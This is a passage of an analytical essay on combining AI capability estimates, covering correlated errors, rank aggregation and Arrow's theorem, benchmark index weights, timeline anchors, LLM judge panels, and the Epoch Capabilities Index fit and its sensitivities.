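The first term comes from error that all the estimators share, so averaging doesn't reduce it. The second term, which comes from error specific to each estimator, shrinks as n grows.

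If five estimators are each as noisy as B (s = 6) and their errors are independent, the variance of their mean is 36 / 5 = 7.2. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 36 × (0.5 + 0.1) = 21.6. Using ten such estimators would reduce it to 19.8, but no number of them could bring it below 18, which is the variance that two independent estimators would give.

Averaging does not cancel errors that estimators share, so a sixth benchmark similar to the first five adds little. AI estimators can share errors in many ways, for instance when several rely on public tasks that models have seen in training. An analyst would gain more from one mediocre estimator with different errors than from several good ones with the same errors.

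### Finding a common unit

An analyst can only average estimates that are in the same unit. A time horizon of 12 hours, 150 points on the ECI and 50 out of 100 on the Intelligence Index have no meaningful average.

In an average of raw percentages, a benchmark on which models' scores differ widely influences the ranking more than one on which they all score about the same, so its real weight is larger than its stated weight. The analyst can remove this effect by standardising each benchmark's scores, which means subtracting the average score of all models from each model's score and dividing the result by the standard deviation.

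Standardising scores can exaggerate small differences on saturated benchmarks. Suppose one model leads another by 3 points on a saturated test where the standard deviation is 1.5, and trails by 20 points on a hard test where it is 20. The first model leads by 2 standard deviations on the saturated test and trails by 1 on the hard test, so averaging standardised scores puts it ahead, while averaging raw scores would put the other model ahead. Yet the 3-point lead might reflect little more than faulty questions.

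Months of progress are a more natural unit. If the ECI has been rising by 15 points a year, a model that is 10 points above its predecessor is eight months ahead. If time horizons have been doubling every four months, a model with three times its predecessor's horizon is log₂(3) × 4, or about 6.3, months ahead. The average is about seven months. But each conversion uses the estimator's own past trend, so every estimator shows about twelve months of progress per year over the period used to estimate that trend. Measuring in months can therefore show whether progress has sped up since then, but not whether the original trend was fast or slow.

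### Ranks and Arrow's theorem

Ranks avoid the problem of units altogether. Each benchmark puts the models in order, and the analyst averages the positions. The cost is that the comparison between two models can depend on a third. Suppose model X beats model Y on three benchmarks out of five, and the analyst then adds a weaker model, Z:

| Benchmark | X without Z | Y without Z | X with Z | Y with Z | Z |
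|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Mean rank | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 2.6 |

Adding Z moves the lead from X to Y, although neither X nor Y has changed. Z pushes X down one place on the two benchmarks where X was already behind and makes no difference on the other three.

No way of combining ranks can avoid every problem of this kind. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more candidates, no voting rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent overall ranking while meeting three modest conditions: X ranks above Y if every voter prefers X, the order of X and Y depends only on how voters order those two, and no single voter decides everything. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) lists the theorem among results that force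 designers to give up at least one desirable property.

If benchmarks are the voters and models are the candidates, mean rank breaks the second condition. Following only one benchmark meets the first two conditions but makes that benchmark a dictator, in Arrow's term. Majority voting meets all three conditions but can fail to produce a ranking. If three benchmarks rank the models X-Y-Z, Y-Z-X and Z-X-Y, then two of the three benchmarks rank X above Y, two rank Y above Z, and two rank Z above X.

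Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt applied this analogy to seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine rankings in *Inherent trade-offs between diversity and stability in multi-task benchmarks* (2024). The more a benchmark's tasks disagreed about which models were best, the more its overall ranking shifted after changes that should not have mattered. This is a problem for the case for averaging, because the disagreement that helps errors cancel also makes the ranking less stable.

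The theorem is less damaging than it sounds, because it concerns rules that must handle every possible set of rankings, and real benchmarks often agree on much of the order. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) looks for ways to make aggregation possible for benchmarks with several criteria. The theorem also covers only rules that use nothing but the order. An average of raw scores compares X with Y in the same way whether or not Z is included, but the analyst must assume that a point means the same on every benchmark. Standardised scores also use more than the order, but adding Z changes the averages and standard deviations, which can reverse the order of two models that were close.

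### The weights in the Artificial Analysis index

Artificial Analysis gives the four categories of its Intelligence Index equal weight, but the weights of the nine benchmarks within them vary. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, four benchmarks make up 60% of the index, at 15% each: AA-Briefcase (office projects), FrontierCode (changes to open-source software), Terminal-Bench-Science and AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge). Three others count for 10% each, and two for 5% each.

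These weights determine how much a gain on one benchmark counts relative to a gain on a very different one. CritPt, which has 40 hard science problems, and HLE-Diamond, which has 1,000 questions, each count for 10%. One more correct answer adds 0.25 index points on CritPt and 0.01 on HLE-Diamond, so one CritPt problem counts as much as 25 HLE-Diamond questions. A gain of 100 Elo points on AA-Briefcase adds 0.75 points to the index, about as much as solving five more of the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench. Of Omniscience's 15%, 10% is for accuracy and 5% is for a low rate of false answers, which rewards a model for declining to answer rather than answering incorrectly.

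The Elo rating has the third-model problem because it depends on which other models have competed. Artificial Analysis freezes each model's rating for the index when the model joins, so later arrivals can't change an old score, but models that joined at different times were rated against different sets of competitors. The published Elo keeps changing, so, as Raschka notes, the average of the four category scores he displays can differ from the official total.

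The weights are round numbers and equal quarters, so they appear to have been chosen by judgement rather than estimated from data. That is defensible given the forecasting literature, but the weights may not suit a particular reader. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* instead weights capabilities by how often they come up in the real tasks of a profession. AA-Briefcase counts for 30% of the company's Finance & Accounting Index, twice its share of the general index.

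Some people average the averages. aidanvyas, in *LLM Benchmark Results*, first gave equal weight to the Intelligence Index and the Vals AI Index, another composite, after multiplying the latter by 100 so that both ran from 0 to 100. That matches the ends of the scales but not what a point means in between. A second version adds the ECI with a weight that depends on the width of its confidence interval:

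weight = 30% × (1 − interval width / range of ECI scores)

If the scores span 30 points, a model with an interval 6 points wide gets an ECI weight of 24%, and one with an interval 15 points wide gets 15%. Like inverse-variance weighting, the formula gives more weight to more precise estimates, whether or not they are biased. The weight also varies by model, so two models' totals no longer measure the same thing.

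### AI Futures' three anchors

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, combines estimates measured in different units to predict when an "automated coder" will arrive. This is an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The group's model originally relied on METR's time horizon alone. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains that nobody knows which time horizon would correspond to an automated coder, and that people disagree strongly about how fast the trend will steepen. In August the group added two more anchors to the model.

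One method extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. In a simplified version, Daniel Kokotajlo puts current uplift at 2, assumes that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and expects an automated coder at an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one must then rise from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings. That is about 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

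The starting value is very uncertain. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thinks is too low because AI enthusiasts were less likely to take part. In a survey by Anthropic, employees' answers averaged 4. With the same growth rate and target, a starting value of 1.2 would give a date in spring 2029, and 4 would give autumn 2027.

The other new anchor is revenue. The leading AI company's annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the ECI. The forecasters extend that trend to the revenue they would expect once an automated coder exists.

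The AI Futures model converts each anchor into a date, so all the estimates are in the same unit. Each forecaster then assigns weights to the three methods. Uplift gets the most weight because the forecasters have a clearer idea of what value to look for and because its trend looks closer to exponential, though they concede that time horizons are easier to measure. Inverse-variance weighting would instead give the most weight to the quantity that is easiest to measure. The forecasters' choice is right if the main danger is bias in converting an anchor into a date.

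Analysts can combine the results of several methods as a weighted mixture of probability distributions instead of averaging the dates. Suppose one method centres on 2028 and another on 2032, each with a standard deviation of one year. If an analyst treats them as independent estimates of the same date and averages them, the result is 2030 with a standard deviation of about 0.7 years. An equal mixture also centres on 2030, but its standard deviation is about 2.2 years because it allows for either method being right. A random-effects analysis also gives a wider range of uncertainty when estimates disagree.

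In this case the three methods gave nearly the same answer. Kokotajlo was struck that they did so "independently", and became slightly more confident as a result. The methods are less independent than that suggests. The same person chose the parameters for all three, and the same model of computing power and software progress converted all three into dates. The revenue anchor also depends on the ECI. The forecasters acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters. Their overall forecasts differed much more than the three methods did. Lifland and colleagues list median dates of November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Eli Lifland.

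Within three months the forecasters had evidence of an error that the anchors had not revealed. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from METR's estimates of progress at Anthropic that AI was already speeding up AI development by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive of their August forecasts had put the chance of a factor that high by November below 4%. METR's estimate is rough, and the forecasters call their explanation of the miss preliminary. If the estimate is about right, though, the model had underestimated how much AI speeds up its own development, and the forecasts from all three anchors relied on that model.

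### Panels of judges

Averaging also comes up within a single estimator when language models do the grading. Artificial Analysis uses panels of three judges from different companies for AA-Briefcase, to reduce favouritism towards models from one family. Only one judge decides each check or comparison, so verdicts aren't averaged, and the same judge always handles a given rubric check. Each judge's bias therefore affects only part of the test, and each check or comparison needs only one verdict.

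*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether averaging across judges improves accuracy. Judges read pairs of correct solutions to questions that leading models had all solved, and picked the solution they thought came from the more capable model. The researchers calibrated these choices on earlier models, then predicted how newer models would do on harder questions.

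The improvement the researchers measured depended heavily on how they averaged their own results. Across 16 newer models and four fields, their method's average squared error was 5.3 times smaller than that of a baseline that gave every new model the earlier models' average ability. A second analysis used the logarithms of the errors and let the method's performance vary between fields, much as random-effects meta-analysis does. It estimated an improvement of about 2.4 times. The interval was wide, from barely any improvement to fivefold, because the method worked much better in coding than in mathematics.

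For each field and period, the researchers compared the average prediction of three judges with the prediction of the single judge that had best predicted the earlier models. The errors were similar in most cases. The average did much better in two mathematics tests, where it cut the squared error from 1.61 to 0.58 for models from early 2024 and from 3.97 to 2.75 for models from early 2025.

Shared errors probably explain why the panel usually gained so little. In the early 2025 test, the judges greatly underestimated the measured ability of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In some other tests, showing a judge more solutions made its predictions worse, which suggests that a consistent bias was building up instead of averaging out.

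The comparison also favored the single judge, because the researchers had already measured the earlier models on harder questions and could use those results to pick a good judge. The panel helped most in the tests where that judge turned out to be a bad choice. Someone choosing between the ECI and METR's time horizon has no such results to guide them, so the protection an average gives against a bad choice matters more.

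## The case for fitting all benchmarks to one statistical scale

Averaging benchmark scores works only if every model has been tested on the same benchmarks, and few have. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so two models released a few years apart may have no useful benchmark in common. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method behind the ECI, used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A complete table would have had 6,802 scores, so more than four-fifths were missing.

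An analyst can treat each benchmark score as evidence of a model's underlying ability, and estimate the abilities and benchmark difficulties that together best explain all the scores. The idea comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams.

### The curve behind the ECI

The ECI assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on three numbers: the model's capability, the benchmark's difficulty and the benchmark's slope. They combine in a logistic curve:

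expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the expected score changes around that point. Epoch AI illustrates this with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4.

| Capability (ECI) | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
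|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models near its difficulty and worse at separating those far above or below it.

The curve can connect two models that share no benchmark through a third model that took both tests. Suppose model P scores 90% on an easy benchmark, model Q scores 40% on a hard one, and both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1. Model R scores 80% on the easy benchmark and 20% on the hard one. By the formula, R's capability is 13.9 points above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 13.9 below the hard one's, so the two difficulties are 27.7 points apart. P is 22.0 points above the easy benchmark. Q is 4.1 points below the hard one, which puts it 23.7 above the easy one. Q's estimated capability is therefore slightly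 higher than P's, although its score was 50 percentage points lower.

That conclusion depends heavily on R. If R had scored 25% on the hard benchmark instead of 20%, Q would be only 20.8 points above the easy benchmark and P would lead. A comparison through a single shared model is exposed to all the noise in that model's scores, so the method needs many models with overlapping tests. When Ho and colleagues included models with fewer scores, more models got implausibly high or low capability estimates.

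### Anchors and constant errors

Benchmark scores alone don't determine the scale's zero point or unit. The expected scores would stay the same if we added 10 to every capability and difficulty, or if we doubled them all and halved every slope. Epoch AI therefore fits the curves on a raw scale, then stretches and shifts the results so that its two anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, have fixed values of 130 and 150.

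Neither anchor has an uncertainty interval, because their scores are fixed by convention. The other models' intervals measure their positions relative to the anchors, so they include any uncertainty about how capable GPT-5 is relative to those models.

A benchmark's difficulty works much like a pollster's house effect in Jackman's model. If a clumsy harness lowers every model's score on one benchmark, the fit will mostly raise that benchmark's estimated difficulty instead of lowering the models' estimated capabilities. In the running example, if estimators A and B had measured many of the same models, A's readings would average eight points above B's, and a joint fit could remove the gap. Weighting the corrected readings 0.9 and 0.1 would then give a mean squared error of 7.2 for the change, the lowest that any fixed weights achieve.

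However, the fit could not show whether A was too high or B too low, so it could not recover the true level. It also corrects only errors that affect all models alike. If one developer trains its model on a benchmark's answers, the fit treats the extra marks as capability.

### What the Bayesian version changed

Ho and colleagues fitted their curves by least squares, choosing the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimised the squared gaps between expected and actual scores. The fit takes a few seconds and gives one best value for each model. Their error bars show how far an estimate can move before the fit becomes 5% worse, so they measure sensitivity and can't be read as probabilities.

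Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian fit, which produces a probability distribution for every capability, difficulty and slope at once. It says it chose this approach because the method naturally produces estimates of uncertainty. A model's published ECI is the mean of its distribution, with an interval that covers the middle 90%. In Epoch AI's data on leading models, OpenAI's o3 has an ECI of 147.1 (145.3 to 148.5) and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro has 144.6 (142.6 to 147.3). These intervals overlap, so a reader should be cautious about the 2.5-point gap.

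The Bayesian version also treats noise differently. In a least-squares fit, a gap of five percentage points counts the same on every benchmark and at every score. But some benchmarks give more erratic results than others, so Epoch AI now estimates a separate noise level for each. It describes the noise with a beta distribution, which produces only values between 0 and 1. If μ is the expected score and σ is the benchmark's noise at an expected score of 50%, then:

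standard deviation = 2 × σ × √(μ × (1 − μ))

With a σ of 10 percentage points, the standard deviation is 10 points when the expected score is 50%, 6 points at 90% and 2 points at 99%. This is sensible because the score of a model that gets nearly everything right has little room to vary.

A Bayesian fit also needs priors, which are assumptions about plausible values before the data come in. Epoch AI's priors for capability and difficulty are flat across a wide range, so they barely influence the result. For slopes and noise levels, the fit estimates typical values from all the benchmarks together. A new benchmark with few scores therefore starts with a typical slope and moves away from it as scores accumulate. The fit doesn't use release dates, developers or training compute, so any rise in the ECI over time comes from the scores.

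Epoch AI clips every score to the range from 0.001 to 0.999 because a beta distribution can't produce exactly 0 or 1. It includes a model only if at least four of the model's normalised scores fall between 0.1 and 0.9, but it then keeps all of that model's scores, including those near 0 and 1. Ho and colleagues had required scores on at least four benchmarks but accepted any values.

The stricter rule excludes models that the available tests can't place on the scale. But a very strong model might not qualify until Epoch AI has enough benchmarks on which the model scores below 90%. METR's 16-hour cut-off has a similar effect on its trend, but Epoch AI can add benchmarks that others have built, whereas METR has to pay for most of its long tasks.

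### How the fit weights conflicting scores

Fitting all benchmarks to one scale amounts to taking a weighted average in which the data determine the weights. The following calculation illustrates this with Epoch AI's figures for WeirdML and ARC-AGI, though the calculation is not Epoch AI's own.

Suppose a model scores 59% on WeirdML and 48% on ARC-AGI. According to the curves, the first score implies a capability of about 150 and the second about 145. The simple average of the two estimates is 147.5.

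Near a score of 50%, an extra ECI point raises the expected score by a quarter of the slope, which is 2 percentage points on WeirdML (slope 0.08) and 5.25 on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21). If both benchmarks have noise of 5 percentage points, a WeirdML score determines the model's ECI to within about 2.5 points and an ARC-AGI score to within about 0.95. Inverse-variance weighting gives ARC-AGI about seven times the weight of WeirdML ((0.21 / 0.08)²), and the joint estimate is about 145.6.

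The weights also depend on where the scores fall. *A benchmark is a sensor* divides a benchmark's noise by the steepness of its curve to find how precisely a score locates a model. In its toy model, a score of 50% leaves an uncertainty of 0.75 ECI points and a score of 95% leaves about 4. The uncertainty grows less in Epoch AI's version, where noise shrinks near the top of the score range. With a σ of 10 percentage points, it is about twice as large at 95% as at 50%. In both versions, saturated benchmarks automatically lose influence, whereas standardised averages can magnify small gaps on them.

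Epoch AI doesn't have to decide how much an ARC-AGI puzzle should count relative to a WeirdML task, whereas Artificial Analysis has to make such choices when it sets its weights. But weights derived from data also have weaknesses. Inverse-variance weights ignore bias, and the most precise benchmark may also be the one that developers have trained for.

The fit also treats disagreement between benchmarks as noise. If a benchmark measures an ability that the others miss, its scores will scatter around the curve, so a fit with a single capability will give it a high noise level or a shallow slope, and less weight, as it would a bad test. The same benchmark would be valuable in an average because its errors differ from the rest. Epoch AI accepts that highly specialised models may get a low ECI despite being very capable in their field.

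Epoch AI still chooses which benchmarks to include. Its *Domain-specific ECI* shows how much that choice affects individual models. It keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general fit, then re-estimates each model's capability using only its scores in one field, such as mathematics or software engineering.

The fit uses one overall score per benchmark, not the answers to individual questions, so the result depends on how questions are grouped into benchmarks. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the answers would be the same. They used overall scores because many benchmarks don't release results for each question.

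### What the Rosetta Stone paper tested

The paper reports capability in raw units. GPT-5 scores 2.65 and the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81, so if that version is the anchor, one raw unit equals about 24 ECI points.

Ho and colleagues checked their scale against METR's time horizons. They used about 60% of the models that had both measures to fit a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon, then tested the line on the rest. The R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, was 0.85. The same test on the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data gave a median R² of 0.62. FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, had an R² of 0.97, but with only about ten models.

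The combined scale predicts time horizons better than a typical benchmark does, but this is less impressive than it looks. Newer models tend to be better at nearly everything, and two measures that both rise with release date will correlate even if they track different abilities.

The capability of leading models rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), or about 13 ECI points. If that trend continues from October 2025, their capability would reach about 4.4 by October 2028.

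As a test, the researchers extended the trend up to September 2024 to forecast the following year. The forecast was slightly too low. They had deliberately chosen a hard starting point, just before the first reasoning models, and every model that later advanced the frontier was a reasoning model. Even on a good scale, extending a straight line can't predict the effect of a new kind of model. When they added the sparse data from before 2023, the estimated trend fell to 0.42 units a year and the forecast missed by more.

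**Detecting acceleration.** A sudden speed-up might be hard to see on individual benchmarks, because models could saturate several in a row either because progress is faster or because the tests are easy. Ho and colleagues simulated hundreds of models and 30 benchmarks, with each model taking a random quarter of the benchmarks. In some simulations, capability began to grow twice as fast at a set date. They fitted a line with one bend to the estimated capabilities of the leading models, and counted an acceleration as detected if the slope after the bend was steep enough relative to the slope before it.

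With moderate noise, this method found a doubling of the rate within two to three months. But in simulations with no acceleration, it falsely reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the period. If an analyst believed there was a 20% chance that progress had recently accelerated, an alarm would raise that chance only to about 40%, even if the method never missed a real acceleration. The researchers recommend using the method to flag cases for further investigation.

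The simulations are also easier for the method than real data, because each simulated model has a single capability, as the method assumes. On real data, the method placed a bend at April 2024, with the slope rising from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. This is a 1.95-fold increase, just short of the twofold threshold the researchers had set.

The trend did not depend much on any particular group of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues refitted the curves 100 times, each time dropping a random share of the benchmarks. The median trend was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64. Changing the benchmark that anchored the raw scale also made little difference.

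Estimates for individual models are less reliable than the overall trend. The fit predicted scores well on benchmarks with more than 40 scores (an average R² of 0.81), but some developers' models consistently deviated from its predictions. On SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software fixes, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests models on images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Whether a second or third capability score would work better is discussed in the case for keeping estimates separate.

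### Perfect scores

Each of the ECI's simplifying rules has drawn criticism or is open to it. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) is the most recent criticism.

Epoch AI records a perfect score as 99.9%, but it could have chosen 99% or 99.99%. In a least-squares fit the choice would hardly matter, since those figures differ by less than one percentage point. But with a beta distribution, the fit depends on the logarithm of the share of wrong answers, so going from 1% wrong to 0.1% is as big a step as going from 0.1% to 0.01%.

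A rough calculation, which is neither Tim H's nor Epoch AI's, gives an idea of the possible size. Suppose a model scores 50% on four benchmarks with a difficulty of 150, and 100% on ten benchmarks with a difficulty of 130. All have ARC-AGI's slope and a σ of 10 percentage points, the value on which Epoch AI centres its prior for typical noise. The four middling scores alone would put the model at 150. If the slopes, difficulties and noise stay fixed, the most likely capability after adding the ten perfect scores depends on the clipping rule:

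| Perfect score recorded as | Most likely capability |
|---|---|
| 99% | 149.2 |
| 99.9% | 150.4 |
| 99.99% | 151.2 |

The choice changes the model's estimate by two points, or about seven weeks of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year. Under the 99% rule, perfect scores lower the estimate, because a model at 150 would usually score above 99% on such easy benchmarks. With one perfect score instead of ten, the range shrinks to about 0.3 points.

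In the real fit, the slopes, difficulties and noise levels would change too, so the effect could be larger or smaller. The requirement for four middling scores limits the effect, since those scores keep the estimate from moving far, but it does not remove the arbitrariness. On a test of 50 questions, 98% and 100% are one answer apart, yet after clipping the step between them is larger than the step from 50% to 90%. Counting right and wrong answers would solve this, because a perfect score on 50 questions would then be weaker evidence than a perfect score on 5,000, but it requires question-level results, which many benchmarks don't release.

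### Missing and selected scores

Missing scores do little harm if they are unrelated to how well the model would have scored, but more if developers publish good results and withhold bad ones. Suppose a developer runs ten benchmarks like WeirdML, each with noise of 10 percentage points, and publishes only the best four scores. Those scores will be about 9 percentage points too high on average, which adds about 4.5 points to the model's estimated capability. With steeper benchmarks like ARC-AGI, the same selection would add about 1.7 points to the estimate.

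Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may cherry-pick results and that relying on their reports alone could bias the index. It also runs some benchmarks itself and collects results from independent leaderboards, which publish scores whether or not they are favorable to the model. This reduces the problem for models with many independent scores, but helps less when a model's qualifying scores come mostly from its developer.

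Ho and colleagues looked for signs of the problem by comparing nine recent benchmarks on which at least one major developer had reported results with ten on which none had. Models' estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the first group, equal to two or three months of progress. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced gaps nearly as large, so the difference was not statistically significant. But with only 19 benchmarks, the test could easily miss a moderate bias. It also compares groups of benchmarks, so it would not reveal that one developer had been more selective than the others.

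### Taking the best score

The paper's data contain another kind of selection. When a model had several scores on one benchmark under different settings, Ho and colleagues used the highest. A good argument for this is that a failure caused by a poor prompt is little evidence of what a model can do.

However, the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high, and the excess grows with the number of attempts. With noise of 3 percentage points between equally good settings, the best of two scores is about 1.7 points too high on average, and the best of five is about 3.5 points too high. Popular models gain the most because more people test them. If every model had the same number of attempts, the benchmark's estimated difficulty would absorb most of the error, as it does when a harness lowers every score.

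The researchers did guard against a more serious version of the problem. They left out systems that developers had built around a model for one benchmark, such as the many specialised agents for SWE-bench Verified, because one exceptional result could distort the model's capability estimate.

### The shape of the curve

The ECI also assumes that scores on every benchmark follow a logistic curve from 0% to 100%, which may not be true of real benchmarks. Guessing gets about 25% on multiple-choice questions with four options, and faulty questions can keep even an excellent model below 100%. If errors in a test hold every strong model at 93%, fitting a curve that continues to 100% will make those models look as though they have reached the limit of their ability.

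Ho and colleagues replaced the logistic curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. The two versions predicted scores almost equally well, with an R² of 0.864 for the logistic curve and 0.868 for the line. This is reassuring for anyone who wants to predict scores or roughly rank models.

If the data can't distinguish between a logistic curve and a straight line, they can't show how far apart two models near the top of a benchmark are. Going from 98% to 99% takes as much extra capability as going from 50% to 67% on a logistic curve, but only as much as going from 50% to 51% on a straight line. Harder benchmarks, where the same models score in the middle of the range, reduce the problem because the two shapes differ much less there.

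## The case for keeping estimates separate and choosing by the question

Using a single capability scale means assuming that the benchmarks behind it measure mostly the same thing. People who prefer to keep estimates separate doubt this. They think estimates often disagree because they measure different abilities, and that combining them can produce a figure that isn't useful for any question people have.

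Suppose model P scores 90 in programming and 30 in chemistry, model Q scores 30 and 90, and model R scores 65 in both. R has the highest average, 65 compared with 60 for P and Q, but a programmer would do better with P and a chemist with Q. The average helps only someone who needs a single model for both jobs.

The ADeLe Team, which promotes an evaluation method of the same name, similarly argues that relying on an overall score from an arbitrary mix of tasks means assuming that the test resembles the model's eventual use. That assumption was reasonable when most AI systems were specialised, but people now use one model for an ever wider range of work.

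How much this matters depends on how far models' abilities differ from one field to another.

### Claudiness

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for a second ability in the scores behind the ECI. It used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that explains the most variation between models. The analysis then finds a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that explains the most of the remaining variation.

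The first component captured about half the variation. All its weights were positive and fairly similar, so it amounts to general capability. The second had positive weights on tests of computer use and office work, and negative weights on tests of vision and on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The five highest-scoring models on it were all Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness".

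The evidence for this component is thin. The component was barely larger than the second component of random data, and Epoch AI had to fill in missing scores from those of similar models before running the analysis. Epoch AI's later *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) does support it, however. It compared Claude models' general ECIs with versions based on one field. Most generations did better in software engineering than their general ECI would suggest, and worse in mathematics. The mathematics gap may be closing, since it was less than one point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

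Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate, and scores rise together only because developers work on all of them. Claudiness is weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

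The difference matters most for abilities that nobody has tested. In the deep world, a high ECI would be good evidence that a model has them, but in the contingent world it would be weak evidence about any task the developer had not worked on. Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual to see whether the results follow general capability, but outsiders can't easily tell what counts as unusual because they don't know what developers have trained for.

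### Why separate abilities are hard to pin down

Even when scores clearly have two dimensions, they don't determine what those dimensions are. Suppose one analyst treats programming ability, c, and mathematical ability, m, as a model's basic abilities. Another could use general ability, g = (c + m) / 2, and a tilt towards programming, d = (c − m) / 2, which is something like Claudiness. Since c = g + d and m = g − d, both descriptions predict exactly the same scores.

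In *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) studied 12 benchmarks, using anchor benchmarks that they assumed each depend on only one skill. With that assumption, they found that separate patterns for each skill better described how models improve with size and training data than a single overall law did. They chose the anchors based on knowledge of the field or earlier studies, so the names of the skills partly reflect what they assumed.

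A four-skill version of the ECI from September 2026 shows how much such assumptions can matter. Its developers added estimates of human performance because most people do well on ARC-AGI's visual puzzles and score close to chance on hard science questions, while many models do the opposite. No single scale can represent both patterns. They named the four skills fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering (mostly older, saturated tests).

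In a leave-one-out test, which predicts each score from a fit that excludes it, the four-skill version beat a one-dimensional version by about 1,000 ± 33. However, the data included human scores, which the one-dimensional version was bound to predict badly, so the gain overstates the evidence for separate abilities among AI models.

The data were also sparse, with only 6% of the table of scores filled, or about six scores for each model or human group. Without further assumptions, repeated runs settled on two different sets of skills. The developers therefore assumed that experts were at least as good as average people at everything and that new models in a family tended to improve on earlier ones.

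All ten runs then agreed on the skills, but four placed the human groups and 18 older or smaller models differently. The best models have probably passed the average person in fluid intelligence in the majority solution, but not in the other. Both solutions fit the scores equally well, so how AI compares with people depends on which solution a reader sees.

### Model size and the general factor

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that an apparent general ability may mostly reflect model size. The study compared two ways of extracting abilities from the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 multiple-choice tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. Factor models, which come from psychology, treat each score as a mixture of hidden abilities and measurement error. Observational scaling laws, which come from computer science, summarise the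 scores as principal components and use those to predict performance on other tasks.

A standard factor model produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation shared across tasks. Kearns interprets this factor as a proxy for an AI model's parameter count. In a new statistical model that lets parameter count influence each ability, no factor dominated, and the three largest accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%.

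Rescaling the scores, rather than adding information about size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor. The new model did both, with the rescaling meant to allow for guessing and for S-shaped growth. When Kearns fitted a factor model to the rescaled scores without any information about size, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same split as in the new model.

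Parameter count also explained less than half the variation in that factor (R² = 0.474). Even if size explained all of it, larger models might really be better at nearly everything, in which case a general score would still be useful.

Kearns then tested how well each method predicted scores on a task left out when estimating the models' abilities, fitting the predictions to the lowest 80% of scores on that task and checking them against the highest 20%. The new model's average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for observational scaling laws and 3.561 for parameter count alone. The gap between the first two was not statistically significant, and a single task accounted for about 70% of it. Those two methods both used five dimensions, so the comparison does not show whether five predict better than one.

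### Two abilities in MMLU

*What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (Paquin and Jain, 2026) used much denser data: the answers of 1,000 open models to all 14,042 MMLU questions. It compared ability in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) with ability in all other subjects, using categories that MMLU's designers had set in advance. The correlation between the two abilities was 0.965. That is very high, but the analysis almost ruled out a correlation above 0.99, and a two-ability model predicted hidden answers better than a one-ability model.

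With about 700,000 hidden answers, even a tiny difference can be statistically clear. The two-ability model improved the total log-probability of those answers by 243.6, which means the typical probability it gave to the actual result rose by only about 0.035%, for instance from 60% to 60.02%.

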